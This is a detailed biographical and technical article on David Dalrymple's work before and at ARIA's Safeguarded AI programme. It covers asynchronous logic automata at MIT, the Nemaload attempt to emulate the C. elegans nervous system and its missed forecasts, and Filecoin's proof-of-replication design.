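# David "davidad" Dalrymple's career and research before ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

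## Who is David Dalrymple, and what did Dalrymple work on at MIT?

David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad" online, is a software engineer and researcher best known for launching Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. The programme seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. Dalrymple joined ARIA in 2023, after working on computer architecture, neuroscience, data storage networks and AI safety. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) still introduced Dalrymple as the programme's director on 28 November 2025. Nora Ammann had taken over as Programme Director by May 2026, the date of Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, and Dalrymple is now Technical Advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page.

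A power grid illustrates the idea. Supply and demand on a grid must match from moment to moment, or the frequency of the current drifts and equipment shuts itself off. Suppose an AI system has learned to control the grid's batteries and generators. Engineers would write a world model, an explicit model that predicts how the world responds to actions. For the grid, it would predict how the frequency changes when a battery discharges or a wind farm drops out. They would also write a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, such as keeping the chance of the frequency leaving a set band below some very small figure. An AI system would then search for a proof that the controller, coupled to the world model, meets the specification. This is formal verification, which covers every case in the model, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tried. ARIA's *Funded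 projects* page calls the product a proof certificate, an argument that a computer can check efficiently. The search may be enormous, but the checker can be small, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. People still have to trust the world model and the specification, because if the model omits some way for a power line to fail, the grid can black out even though the proof is valid.

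ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced the programme's launch and described a plan centred on a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits, for example when balancing an electricity grid. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on such gatekeepers is less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI to tools for modelling and proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

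### Career timeline

These dates come from Dalrymple's own CV, which has not caught up with the change of director.

| Years | Post or study |
|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC): bachelor's degrees in mathematics and in computer science |
| 2006–2008 | MIT: master's degree in media technology |
| 2008–2010 | MIT: doctoral study in AI, unfinished |
| 2010–2011 | Independent scientist, on a personal grant from Google co-founder Larry Page |
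| 2011–2012 | Harvard: doctoral study in biophysics, unfinished |
| 2012–2013 | MIT research affiliate, coordinating an attempt to simulate a worm's nervous system |
| 2014 | Twitter: senior software engineer on the cache system |
| 2015 | Summer fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation |
| 2017–2023 | Protocol Labs, half-time: research scientist and co-inventor of Filecoin, a data storage network |
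| 2021–2023 | University of Oxford: research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute |
| From 2023 | ARIA: Programme Director, later Technical Advisor |

Dalrymple received the master's degree from MIT at 16 and, according to the CV, is still the youngest person to have received a graduate degree there.

### The trouble with conventional processors

Dalrymple did his master's work at MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms under its director, Neil Gershenfeld. It was part of a project called Conformal Computing, whose members wanted computers that could cover a surface or fill a volume and that anyone could enlarge by adding more of the same material.

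In the master's thesis *Asynchronous Logic Automata* (2008), Dalrymple argued that conventional processors are badly suited to this. Nearly all of them follow a design that dates back to John von Neumann in the 1940s. The processor carries out instructions in sequence and can read any address in a separate memory as though all addresses were equally close, while a global clock keeps the whole chip in step. But information actually has to travel from one place to the next, which takes time. The clock must therefore tick slowly enough for the longest journey to finish, and shorter steps have to wait. Adding more processors does not solve the problem, because a program split into parallel threads still doesn't specify where the threads are relative to one another or to memory. Distributing the clock signal also uses power, as does updating regions of the chip that have no work to do.

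Dalrymple's solution was to include distance in the programming model. A program would be laid out in space, like a circuit diagram, so the programmer could see how far each signal had to travel.

Cellular automata, grids of identical cells that each update based only on their neighbours, were the natural starting point. Roger Banks had proved in a 1970 MIT thesis that cells with two states and four neighbours can compute anything a computer can, but his construction is very inefficient. Dalrymple estimated that a full adder, the small circuit that adds two bits and a carry, would take over 3,000 of Banks's cells, or about 90,000 transistors.

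The first improvement was to give every cell a whole logic gate. In this "Logic CA", each cell holds one bit. At each clock tick, the cell replaces its bit with *g*(*a*, *b*), where *g* is AND, OR, XOR or NAND, and *a* and *b* are the current bits of two neighbours chosen in advance from the eight around it. An adder now needs six cells of 340 transistors each, or 2,040 transistors in total, about 44 times fewer than before.

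### How a cell works without a clock

Removing the clock required a different kind of cell. An asynchronous logic automaton (ALA) cell stores only its fixed settings, which specify its gate, the neighbours it reads from and the neighbours it writes to. The links between cells hold the bits as tokens. In each direction, a link is either empty or holds one token with a value of 0 or 1. A cell may fire when every input link it uses holds a token and every output link it uses is empty. When it fires, it removes the input tokens, applies its gate and puts the result on each output link.

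Take an AND cell that reads from the west and the south and writes to the north and the east.

1. A 0 arrives from the west. The southern link is empty, so the cell does nothing. The western neighbour cannot send another bit meanwhile, because its output link is still full.
2. A 1 arrives from the south. Both inputs are ready, but suppose that an old token still sits on the eastern output link. The cell goes on waiting.
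3. The eastern neighbour consumes the old token. Both output links are now empty, and the cell is free to fire.
4. The cell removes the 0 and the 1, computes 0 AND 1 = 0, and places a 0 on each output link. Its input links are empty again, so the neighbours to the west and south can send their next bits.

These rules require a cell to fire eventually but set no time limit. A slow cell delays the answer without changing it, because its neighbours cannot overwrite a token it has not yet read or run ahead without a token it has not yet sent. Dalrymple took the firing rule from Petri nets, a mathematical description of concurrent processes in which tokens move around a graph, and specifically from a simple class of them known as marked graphs. In the clocked version, two signals that had to meet at a gate needed paths of equal length, so designers padded the shorter one with extra cells. An ALA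 does not need this padding because the early signal waits for the other.

In hardware, each link would have two capacitors, one for a 0 and one for a 1. Charging one signals both that a bit is ready and what its value is. The next cell acknowledges the bit by discharging the capacitor. In Dalrymple's accounting, only a cell with more outputs than inputs must draw power, and only a cell with more inputs than outputs must give off heat. The AND cell above took in two tokens and sent out two, so by this accounting it need do neither, even though its inputs cannot be worked out from its outputs.

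### Circuits that grow

In the thesis, Dalrymple acknowledged a serious practical drawback: before an ALA could do anything useful, somebody had to load every cell's settings at once. Gershenfeld, Dalrymple and colleagues dealt with this in *Reconfigurable Asynchronous Logic Automata (RALA)*, a paper for the programming languages conference POPL in January 2010. Their version has eight cell types. Four are logic gates, one transports tokens, and two create or destroy tokens on command. The eighth is the "stem" cell, named after the biological kind because it can turn into any of the others.

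A chain of stem cells passes a stream of tokens to the cell at its tip, which reads them as instructions. Three bits either name a direction or mark an end. If they name a direction, the neighbouring cell on that side becomes a stem cell and the chain's new tip. If they mark an end, the tokens that follow specify which gate the tip will become, where its inputs and outputs lie and which tokens it starts with. The tip then becomes that gate and detaches, and the cell behind it becomes the new tip. Because the chain can fold and retreat in this way, a single stream of bits can lay out a whole circuit from one entry point. The process needs no operating system to oversee it, and it needs no start signal because each finished cell waits for valid inputs. The paper's worked example is a linear feedback shift register, a small loop of cells that generates a pseudo-random sequence of bits.

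### What the team built, and what held it back

Most of the results are simulations and circuit designs. Dalrymple wrote a simulator in C that keeps a list of the cells ready to fire and picks one at random at each step, which suits a model whose answers should not depend on the order of firing. The larger demonstrations in the thesis used the older, clocked Logic CA. One recovered the letters "CBA" after a round of encryption and a round of decryption. Another sorted four numbers using bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order. A sequential computer needs on the order of *n*² comparisons to sort *n* items this way, but a grid of cells can compare many separate pairs at once and finish in about *n* rounds. Gershenfeld and colleagues likewise described sorting and matrix multiplication as linear-time operations. This speed requires more hardware, since the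 number of comparators at work has to grow with the list.

The wider project produced some physical devices. Collaborators at North Dakota State University built an 8-by-8 array of microcontrollers that ran a Logic CA simulator. In *Circuit Design for Logic Automata*, Chen (2009) reported a working test chip for a related analog model, whose cells handle probabilities instead of definite bits. For ALA itself, Chen designed a library of cells for a 90-nanometre manufacturing process. Green (2010) completed and simulated detailed layouts, but wrote in *ALA ASIC* that the team had not yet fabricated any ALA designs.

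Gershenfeld and colleagues estimated that an ALA cell built directly in hardware would take about 100 transistors, or 1,000 if reconfigurable, and use on the order of 10⁻¹³ joules per update. An ordinary microprocessor imitating the same cell would use about 10⁻⁷ joules, a million times as much. That comparison favours ALA, because nobody with an ordinary microprocessor needs to imitate ALA cells. Green made a fairer comparison by designing the same three-bit shift register both from ALA cells and as a conventional clocked circuit. In simulation, the ALA version ran at 1.23 GHz against 5.68 GHz, needed 340 transistors against 78, and used 0.717 picojoules against 0.0196, about 37 times as much energy. Green pointed out that these figures omit the power needed to supply the clock, which might double the conventional circuit's total, but ALA would still use about 18 times as much energy. Green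 expected better cell designs to narrow the gap to a level comparable with that of reprogrammable chips, which engineers already accept as a compromise.

Gershenfeld (2011), in *Aligning the representation and reality of computation with asynchronous logic automata*, estimated that ALA would perform roughly 100 times fewer operations per watt than the best supercomputers of the day. That estimate looks unreliable because it doesn't match its own assumptions. Gershenfeld assumed 10⁻¹³ joules per token update and about 100 tokens passing through 100 cells for each operation. That comes to 10⁻⁹ joules per operation, or a billion operations per joule, but the article gives ten million. Green's like-for-like circuit is the better guide, though it is very small. Either way, Gershenfeld accepted that ALA carries an overhead, and argued that it is justified when design, verification and testing cost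 more than the last bit of performance is worth.

ALA faced obstacles besides efficiency. It could not sensibly run the huge stock of existing sequential software, because such programs are written for a single pointer stepping through a list of instructions. Programmers had to place cells themselves, and Green likened the available tools to an assembler, the most basic sort of programming aid. Dalrymple also identified a geometric limit. After *n* steps across a *k*-dimensional grid, a signal can reach on the order of *n*ᵏ cells, but a problem that splits into *k* parts at every level has *k*ⁿ parts after *n* levels, which soon becomes a far larger number. Deeply recursive problems therefore need fast links between distant cells. Dalrymple suggested adding a layer of long-range wiring, which would have been a considerable departure from a model built on locality.

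In hindsight, the claim most suggestive of Safeguarded AI is Gershenfeld and colleagues' argument that chip designers could check one cell thoroughly and then test the whole program by simulating it in software. They argued that local rules guarantee the hardware will behave as the simulation does. This falls short of the formal verification that matters for Safeguarded AI, because a simulation covers only the runs that someone chose to simulate. Neither the thesis nor the POPL paper contains proofs that a particular program meets a specification. Dalrymple's CV doesn't link the MIT research to AI safety, and no known statement by Dalrymple does either.

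### From Minsky and Sussman to neuroscience

Dalrymple was already interested in artificial intelligence at MIT. The thesis lists "strong AI and the Singularity" among the uses for massively parallel hardware, along with the simulation of human brains. Its two readers were Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and Gerald Sussman, an MIT professor of electrical engineering. Dalrymple thanked Minsky for "immensely valuable oral history" and Sussman for helping to limit the project's goals. Dalrymple still hoped to run Minsky's "Emotion Machine" on ALA hardware. This was a proposed design for a mind in which many agents act at the same time and a hierarchy of critics decides which of them to switch on. Dalrymple thought the uneven parallelism of ALA cells would suit it.

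After the master's degree, Dalrymple began a doctorate, which the CV lists as "AI under Minsky and Sussman", and left it unfinished in 2010. In 2010 and 2011 Dalrymple was a teaching assistant for three runs of "The Society of Mind", Minsky's course on the idea that intelligence arises from many simple processes that are not intelligent on their own. Dalrymple also gave a guest lecture in the course, "Mind vs. Brain: Confessions of a Defector", on 30 November 2011 according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *David Dalrymple* profile.

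By then Dalrymple had changed fields. In the summer of 2010 they attended the graduate programme at Singularity University, a Californian organisation that taught emerging technologies, and got what the CV calls a "whirlwind introduction" to subjects from synthetic biology to robotics. Dalrymple decided to concentrate on neuroscience after that summer, according to *David Dalrymple*, a biography from the Synthetic Neurobiology Group, the MIT laboratory they later worked with. Larry Page's grant paid for the following year, which Dalrymple spent teaching themself probability theory and machine learning and writing software to pick out the signals of individual cells in video of fluorescent bacteria.

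## Why did the attempt to simulate a worm's nervous system fail?

Dalrymple next set out to "upload" *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long, meaning to copy the workings of its nervous system into a computer. Dalrymple called the project Nemaload and intended it as a Harvard doctoral thesis, according to the post *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience* (davidad, 2012). It ended without a working simulation, and nobody has yet uploaded a worm. Dalrymple ran out of money early, and the tools were much further from ready than Dalrymple had believed.

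The aim was to emulate the worm's nervous system, which is harder than simulating it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches an animal's outputs by any means, and an emulation as one that produces them through the same internal causes. It gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably make up an answer about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions.

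### Why the worm looked easy

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons by the usual count, though some recent work puts the number at 300. A human brain has roughly a hundred billion. In 1986, John White and colleagues published the worm's connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons. It contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a transmitter onto another, and 600 gap junctions, which join neurons electrically. The work took 15 years, much of it spent tracing neurons in coloured pen across printed electron microscope images.

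The worm has other advantages. Light can reach its neurons while it is alive, biologists can easily alter its genes, and individuals are nearly identical genetically. Computing power was not an obstacle. Dalrymple pointed out that some human cortical neurons each have 10,000 synapses, more than the worm has in total, and expected the simulation to run in real time on a laptop, with most of the effort going into the graphics and the physics of the virtual body.

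Others had already tried to simulate the worm's nervous system. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, a 2025 essay by a researcher in the field, describes a model from Hiroshima University that responded to virtual pokes on the head. Its makers did not know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that made the virtual worm respond correctly. OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, also lacked data. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that biologists had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that carry electrical signals through a cell's membrane, so the OpenWorm team had to estimate the rest from other species.

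### A circuit diagram without its components

In 2011 Dalrymple argued that the connectome was "not actually very helpful" for emulation, comparing it to a circuit diagram that shows only the wires and none of the component symbols.

A simple model of a neuron shows the problem. The blogger jefftk (2014), in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, described a neuron that fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. In symbols, neuron *i* fires when

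Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ > *θ*ᵢ

where *x*ⱼ is 1 if neuron *j* is firing and 0 otherwise, *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from *j* to *i*, and *θ*ᵢ is the threshold. A negative weight means that *j* inhibits *i*.

The same wiring can compute different functions, depending on a neuron's threshold and the weights of its inputs. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each with a weight of 1. If the threshold is 0.5, either input can make it fire, so it works as an OR gate. If the threshold is 1.5, it needs both and works as an AND gate. If the threshold is 0.5 but the second weight is −1, the first input makes the neuron fire unless the second is active. Real worm neurons are harder to describe, because most are thought to pass on graded signals instead of firing all-or-nothing.

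Learning makes the gap more serious. A worm can learn to associate a certain temperature with food and then seek out that temperature. According to jefftk, it does this by changing the strengths of its connections, without growing new ones. Two worms with the same connectome could therefore have different habits.

Dalrymple's final goal was to upload worms that had learned different behaviours and show that each simulation reproduced what its own worm had learned. jefftk proposed much the same test of success, using two groups of worms trained to respond to a stimulus in opposite ways. A model of a generic worm would fail because it would respond the same way for both groups.

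### Stimulate, record, model, repeat

Dalrymple therefore needed measurements from living worms. The established method was patch clamping, in which a researcher attaches an electrode to an individual cell. With effort, this works on about three neurons at once, according to Asterisk. Optogenetics offered a way to reach many more. Biologists genetically alter neurons so that light can switch them on or off, and they had first done this in *C. elegans* in 2005. Dalrymple proposed an automated loop:

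1. Engineer a worm whose neurons respond to light and also glow when active. Aim light at a single neuron to stimulate it.
2. Record how the rest of the network responds.
3. Use the recording to update a statistical model of the whole nervous system.
4. Let the model choose the most useful neuron to stimulate next, and repeat thousands of times.

The stimulation is meant to separate cause from correlation. If neuron B always becomes active just after neuron A, A may drive B, or a third neuron may drive both, with its signal reaching B later. Hours of passive recording might fit both explanations. If the experimenter activates only A, B should respond in the first case but not in the second.

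Using the model to select experiments saves time, because it can identify those whose results would show which of the remaining explanations are wrong. There are too many combinations of neurons to test them all. A worm with 302 neurons has 45,451 possible pairs and about 4.5 million possible triples, and neurons stimulated together may have effects that none of them has alone.

Dalrymple knew about some of the difficulties. The worm's body acts as a cylindrical lens that distorts light entering and leaving it, and its neurons are spread through three dimensions with little symmetry. Dalrymple hoped to overcome these problems with clever optics and computation. The code published by Project Nemaload includes a display program for a light-field microscope, which can capture a whole volume in one exposure, and software for working out a worm's posture from a stack of images. It also includes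 a small artificial network on which to practise inferring how neurons behave. But Dalrymple never completed the automated machine that was supposed to run the loop.

Using light to record and control neurons at the same time is also awkward. In *TWISP* (2023), Sharma and colleagues pointed out that the blue light biologists typically use to record neural activity also activates Chrimson, a light-sensitive channel, at about 35% of its peak current. An experimenter using both would therefore disturb the network while recording from it.

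### The forecasts

In 2011 Dalrymple expected to finish in two or three years, and wrote on the forum LessWrong that they would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. When another commenter asked for something more precise, Dalrymple gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance by 1 January 2020.

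These forecasts correspond to odds of about 3 to 1 and 499 to 1. The first miss was ordinary, but the second is much harder to excuse, because someone whose 99.8% forecasts are well calibrated gets only one in 500 wrong. Dalrymple gave a 24% chance of missing the 2014 date and a 0.2% chance of missing both dates, so even after missing the first, Dalrymple should have expected only a 1 in 120 chance of missing the second. This left almost no room for the possibility that the first delay would reveal a deeper problem.

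When asked about this at the time, Dalrymple attributed 0.04 of the remaining 0.2 percentage points to some event that disrupted neuroscience and 0.16 to the worm simply being that hard to simulate. Dalrymple readily agreed that the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, was probably at work, but kept the estimate. Another commenter made a better forecast, giving a 90% chance that there would be no emulation by 2015, mainly on the grounds that doctoral students are usually far too optimistic in their first years.

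Both forecasts were recorded on PredictionBook, a site for tracking predictions, although one later account said that nobody had done so. The original discussion links to both entries, and a reader later noted there that both had been judged wrong. Dalrymple had declined to set an objective standard for success, preferring to judge by whether the result felt satisfying, but no simulation came close enough for this to matter.

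### Why Dalrymple stopped

Nemaload more likely ended in 2013 than in 2012, the date Asterisk gives. Dalrymple's CV lists the coordinating role at MIT as lasting until 2013, and the project gives its own dates as "circa 2011–2013". Several of its code repositories last changed between August and November 2013, and one changed as late as April 2014.

In an October 2021 post-mortem, Dalrymple said that the full project needed about $1 million, but Larry Page had provided only on the order of $10,000 and the investor Peter Thiel on the order of $100,000. He had written earlier on the question-and-answer site Quora that a million dollars at the start would have prevented the cancellation.

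The post-mortem also explained why academic laboratories had not taken up the idea. Scientists building a career do best with projects that advance one speciality, but Nemaload required progress in several at once. Partial results would have had little scientific value, since an emulation needs every part of the system to work. The project also had no medical application that might have attracted funders. Zanichelli and colleagues see the same mismatch between academia and brain emulation generally, and recommend focused research organisations, which are set up for a single large engineering project outside the usual academic structure.

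Nemaload left few publications. A Protocol Labs biography of Dalrymple credits the project with a paper in *Nature Methods*. This is probably the 2014 demonstration of light-field microscopy in worms by Robert Prevedel and colleagues, since Nemaload also worked on such microscopes. Dalrymple did not co-author it, and the CV lists no *Nature Methods* paper. Dalrymple did contribute to a 2013 survey of neural recording methods, but it was mostly theoretical.

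It seems unlikely that $1 million would have been enough. According to Asterisk, a much brighter and more sensitive family of calcium indicators, the proteins that make active neurons glow, appeared only between 2013 and 2015. Faster microscopes arrived in the same period. A well-equipped laboratory didn't publish a large-scale version of the first half of Dalrymple's loop until 2023, and that work didn't produce an emulation.

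### Was Dalrymple right about the connectome?

That laboratory was Andrew Leifer's at Princeton. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used a light-sensitive system that their imaging light did not activate. They stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording activity across the worm's head. They used 113 immobilised worms, in sessions of up to 40 minutes. This allows up to about 9,000 stimulations, which matches the "thousands" Dalrymple had called for. But the team chose the neurons mostly at random, whereas Dalrymple wanted a model to choose them.

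The published atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. Randi and colleagues counted a pair as functionally connected only if the second neuron responded reliably when they stimulated the first. Only 1,310 of the measured pairs, or about 6%, met this criterion.

They then tested how well the connectome could predict these responses, using a model that took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and estimated from gene expression whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory. The model's *R*², a measure of fit, was below zero, which means that the model did worse than predicting the average response for every pair. So far, this is what one would expect from Dalrymple's argument.

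Randi and colleagues next fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to their measurements, while allowing no connections outside the wiring diagram. In Dalrymple's analogy, they filled in many of the missing component symbols. The fit improved but was still poor. Part of the reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to cells the neuron isn't wired to. In mutant worms with defective neuropeptide release, responses agreed somewhat better with the anatomy. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through neuropeptides. The circuit diagram was therefore missing some connections as well as the components, while Dalrymple's analogy covered only the missing components.

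Some of the mismatch may come from the model's simplifying assumptions. The worms were also from an engineered strain that crawled unusually slowly. Before the team immobilised them, they moved at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms.

Later work found a closer match between the connectome and the worm's neural activity. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes a preprint in which Leifer's team trained a model on part of the atlas and tested it on the rest. The model predicted responses well when it had to send signals along the worm's real wiring, but poorly when the team scrambled the wiring or removed the constraint. The researchers concluded that most signals do travel along the wiring, often by complicated, indirect routes.

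The connectome was also useful long before an atlas existed. According to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, the biologist Martin Chalfie used it to predict which neurons make a worm back away from a touch on the head and move forward after a touch on the tail. He confirmed the prediction by destroying those neurons with a laser, and called the connectome "absolutely critical" to the work.

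Dalrymple was right that a connectome is not enough for an emulation and that researchers need to stimulate neurons to find out what the connections do. But his description of the connectome as "not actually very helpful" was too strong, because the wiring is quite informative when combined with functional measurements.

### What is still missing

The atlas would not pass Dalrymple's test, because it combines data from many animals. A 40-minute session with one stimulation every 30 seconds allows at most 80 stimulations per worm, and the head alone has 188 neurons. The atlas therefore describes a typical worm and cannot capture what a particular worm has learned. An immobilised worm also can't perform most of its learned behaviour.

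Recording from moving worms has improved as well. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers recorded about 150 head neurons in each of roughly 60 freely moving worms. That is about half the nervous system, and no large dataset yet reaches the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues require to call a model "whole brain". The recordings were also slow, at 1.7 measurements per second.

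Modellers can now compare their work with the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, covers a core group of neurons involved in moving forward and reversing. The researchers stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time and produced a map to compare with the atlas. This checks the model's inner workings directly, but only for a small part of the nervous system.

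Models of the whole animal are usually easier to judge by how they move, but this can be misleading. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that combines the worm's nervous system with a virtual body, reproduces its zigzag crawl. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed how little realistic movement can prove. They connected a simulated fruit fly to a simulated worm connectome whose connection strengths were based on synapse counts, as in BAAIWorm. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body went to the worm's sensory neurons through random connections, and an artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs.

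The researchers left the connectome unchanged and trained only this last network, rewarding it for imitating real flies. The fly walked very realistically, but Brunton and colleagues called the result "biologically meaningless". They argued that a randomly wired network could have replaced the connectome, because all the learning happened in the part that controlled the legs.

A sufficiently flexible controller can learn to make almost anything crawl or walk, which is a good reason to prefer Dalrymple's test to one based on lifelike movement. Reproducing the habits of one trained worm, as his test requires, would be much harder without training the model on those habits, because the information would have to come from that worm's nervous system.

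Forecasters on the site Metaculus estimate that a digital model of the worm's nervous system will match its full range of behaviour with at least 90% accuracy in 2050 (*When will a digital model of the C. elegans nervous system reproduce…*). Only 14 people have contributed, so this is weak evidence, but the estimate is 36 years later than the date to which Dalrymple gave a 76% chance.

### From worms to humans

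Dalrymple had always seen the worm as a first step. In 2012 Dalrymple expected a successful worm upload would help show how much computing power a human upload would need, to within a factor of ten or a hundred. Dalrymple also foresaw that sceptics would dismiss a simulated worm because it did not model learning.

In 2023 Dalrymple returned to the subject with a proposal for uploading humans, and thought it might work before 2040 given unlimited funding. The same objection came up, that the uploads might not be able to learn. An uploaded person could perhaps remember life before the upload but form no lasting memories afterwards, which would greatly limit what they could do. Dalrymple did not pursue the proposal, and joined ARIA that year to work on Safeguarded AI.

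## What did Dalrymple work on at Protocol Labs?

Dalrymple's next major project after Nemaload began in 2017 at Protocol Labs, a company that builds systems for storing and sharing data without a central operator. Dalrymple worked first on the company's storage network, Filecoin, and later on longer-term research.

### Filecoin and its inventors

Filecoin is a marketplace for disk space, launched in October 2020. Clients pay storage providers in a digital currency, also called Filecoin, and the network records the deals on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain and check. According to Protocol Labs' white paper, *Filecoin* (2017), providers pay a deposit and lose part of it if they cannot prove that they still have the data.

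Providers also earn new coins by adding blocks to the ledger. A provider's chance of being chosen to add a block in each round equals its share of the storage in use, so one with 2% of the storage has a 2% chance. Splitting into ten accounts doesn't improve its odds, because each account has only a tenth of the chance. But claiming storage that doesn't exist would be very profitable, so the network needs a way to catch false claims.

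Dalrymple's CV lists them as a co-inventor of "the Filecoin protocol suite". The project was already three years old when they joined. Juan Benet wrote the original white paper in 2014, and Benet and Nicola Greco developed the 2017 version. In that version, Protocol Labs credited Dalrymple with suggesting "the orderbook paradigm and other ideas". An order book is a list of open offers, in this case clients' bids for storage and providers' asking prices.

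Dalrymple's best-documented contribution is to proof of replication, a protocol by which a storage provider shows that it holds a separate physical copy of some data. Dalrymple co-wrote the 2017 report that introduced it. Patent Leaderboard's *Juan Batiz-Benet* lists Dalrymple, Benet and Greco as the inventors on two US patents from 2020, one on replication and one on consensus, the process by which a network's computers agree on what the ledger contains. Other parts of Filecoin were not Dalrymple's work. Protocol Labs' *Power Fault Tolerance* (2017) credits only Benet and Greco with the idea of weighting participants in a consensus protocol by their "power", such as the storage they contribute.

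### How a provider proves that it holds a copy

Suppose a client pays for three copies of a file. Older proofs of storage let the client ask for evidence about randomly chosen parts of the file. These show that the provider can produce the file, but a provider with one copy could pass all three sets of checks. Benet, Dalrymple and Greco (2017), in *Proof of Replication*, described three ways to cheat:

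- **Sybil attack:** One provider poses as several and keeps a single copy between them.
- **Outsourcing attack:** The provider keeps nothing and quickly fetches the data from somebody else when a check arrives.
- **Generation attack:** The provider acts as its own client and "stores" a file that a small program can recreate on demand, such as a very long pseudo-random sequence. It then collects rewards for disk space it isn't using.

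Their solution was to make every copy different, and slow to produce.

1. The provider encodes the file with a key that is unique to that copy. The encoding, called Seal, cuts the file into blocks and mixes each encrypted block into the next one before encrypting it. Nobody can start on block 50 before finishing block 49, so extra processors don't help. Seal then repeats the whole pass many times.
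2. The provider publishes a short fingerprint of the encoded copy, along with a proof that it did the encoding correctly.
3. The network later picks a random piece of the encoded copy and challenges the provider to prove that it has it.
4. The provider must send a proof that matches the fingerprint before a deadline, which is shorter than the time Seal takes.

Benet and colleagues suggested that Seal should take 10 to 100 times as long as an honest reply. If an honest reply takes one second and Seal takes 100, the network could set a deadline of ten seconds. An honest provider with a slow connection would still pass, but a cheating provider who began encoding only when the challenge arrived would be about 90 seconds late. The replication patent has the same rule, according to the abstract in StorageNewsletter's *Protocol Labs Assigned Patent*.

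A provider posing as three now needs three different encoded copies, and it can't use one to produce the others in time. Recreating or fetching the original file doesn't help, because the provider would still have to encode it. But a provider could pay somebody else to keep the *encoded* copy and fetch only the piece it needs. Benet and colleagues acknowledged that a provider which keeps passing might merely have "sufficiently fast access" to the data. A separate copy would still exist, though perhaps not where the client thinks it is.

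Each challenge covers only a small part of the copy, so the network needs many of them. A provider that has deleted 1% of a copy passes a single random check with probability 0.99. It passes 300 independent checks with probability

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. Smaller deletions are harder to catch. A provider that has deleted only 0.1% passes 300 checks about 74% of the time, and the network would need about 3,000 checks to bring that down to 5%.

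These checks show that the provider had the data at particular moments. Benet and colleagues proposed a "proof of spacetime" to cover a whole period without requiring a client to be always online. The provider derives each challenge from its previous proof, so it cannot compute a challenge until it has answered the one before. A long chain of valid proofs therefore takes time to build, and a client can check it afterwards.

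### What the proof assumes

The deadline works only if no cheat can run Seal much faster than the designers expected. If encoding is supposed to take 100 times as long as the time allowed for a reply, a provider whose hardware encoded 100 times faster could delete its copy and recreate it each time a challenge arrived. The challenges also have to be unpredictable, or a provider could prepare the answers in advance and delete everything else.

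Later research at Protocol Labs narrowed the original claim. *PoReps* (2018) states that a proof of replication cannot guarantee that a provider stores data redundantly, so that one copy would survive the loss of another. Instead of storing two encoded copies, A and B, a provider could store A and the bitwise difference between A and B. This uses as much space, and the provider can quickly rebuild B to answer a challenge, but if it loses A, it loses both copies. The provider gains nothing by doing this, so the problem may be minor in practice. According to *Scaling proof-of-replication for Filecoin mining* (2018), the proof does guarantee that the provider uses as much space as the copies it claims to store would need and can retrieve the file.

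The 2017 report was also unfinished. It contains no proof that Seal is secure, and its section on practical constructions consists of two brief notes under a heading marked "TODO".

### What Filecoin uses now

Filecoin's deployed version also encodes files slowly, but the slow part is making the key, whereas in the 2017 design it was encrypting the file itself over and over. Filecoin's *Stacked DRG PoRep* credits the newer design to the cryptographer Ben Fisch. To make the key, the provider labels the points in a large network of linked points, computing each label from the labels of earlier points. The links force much of this work to happen in sequence. The provider then uses the final labels as the key to encode the file. *Filecoin Proof of Useful Space* gives a security proof for this version.

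Filecoin has also changed its source of randomness. The 2017 white paper's design drew random numbers from Filecoin's own blockchain, so a provider might withhold a new block if the resulting numbers were unfavourable. Filecoin now relies on drand, a public service that publishes random values at regular intervals. As Filecoin's *DRAND* explains, a fixed group of computers signs a message in each round, and at least a set number of them must take part to produce the signature. Fewer computers than that cannot produce it early, and anyone can check the result. Filecoin bases all the random numbers in its protocol on this signature.

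A group called the League of Entropy launched the first production version of drand in August 2020, with Filecoin as its first user, according to *How a Decentralized Randomness Beacon Could Boost Cryptographic Security* (2020). This connects drand to Protocol Labs but not to Dalrymple, whose CV doesn't mention it.

### Category theory and "Dioptics"

By 2019 Dalrymple was working on category theory, the mathematics of how parts with defined inputs and outputs compose into larger systems. A category has types of object and arrows between them. If one arrow turns addresses into map coordinates and another turns coordinates into weather forecasts, the two compose into an arrow from addresses to forecasts. One of the rules of composition is that joining three arrows in a row must give the same result whether the first two or the last two are joined first. Category theory is attractive because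 someone who understands the parts and the rule for joining them can work out what the whole system does.

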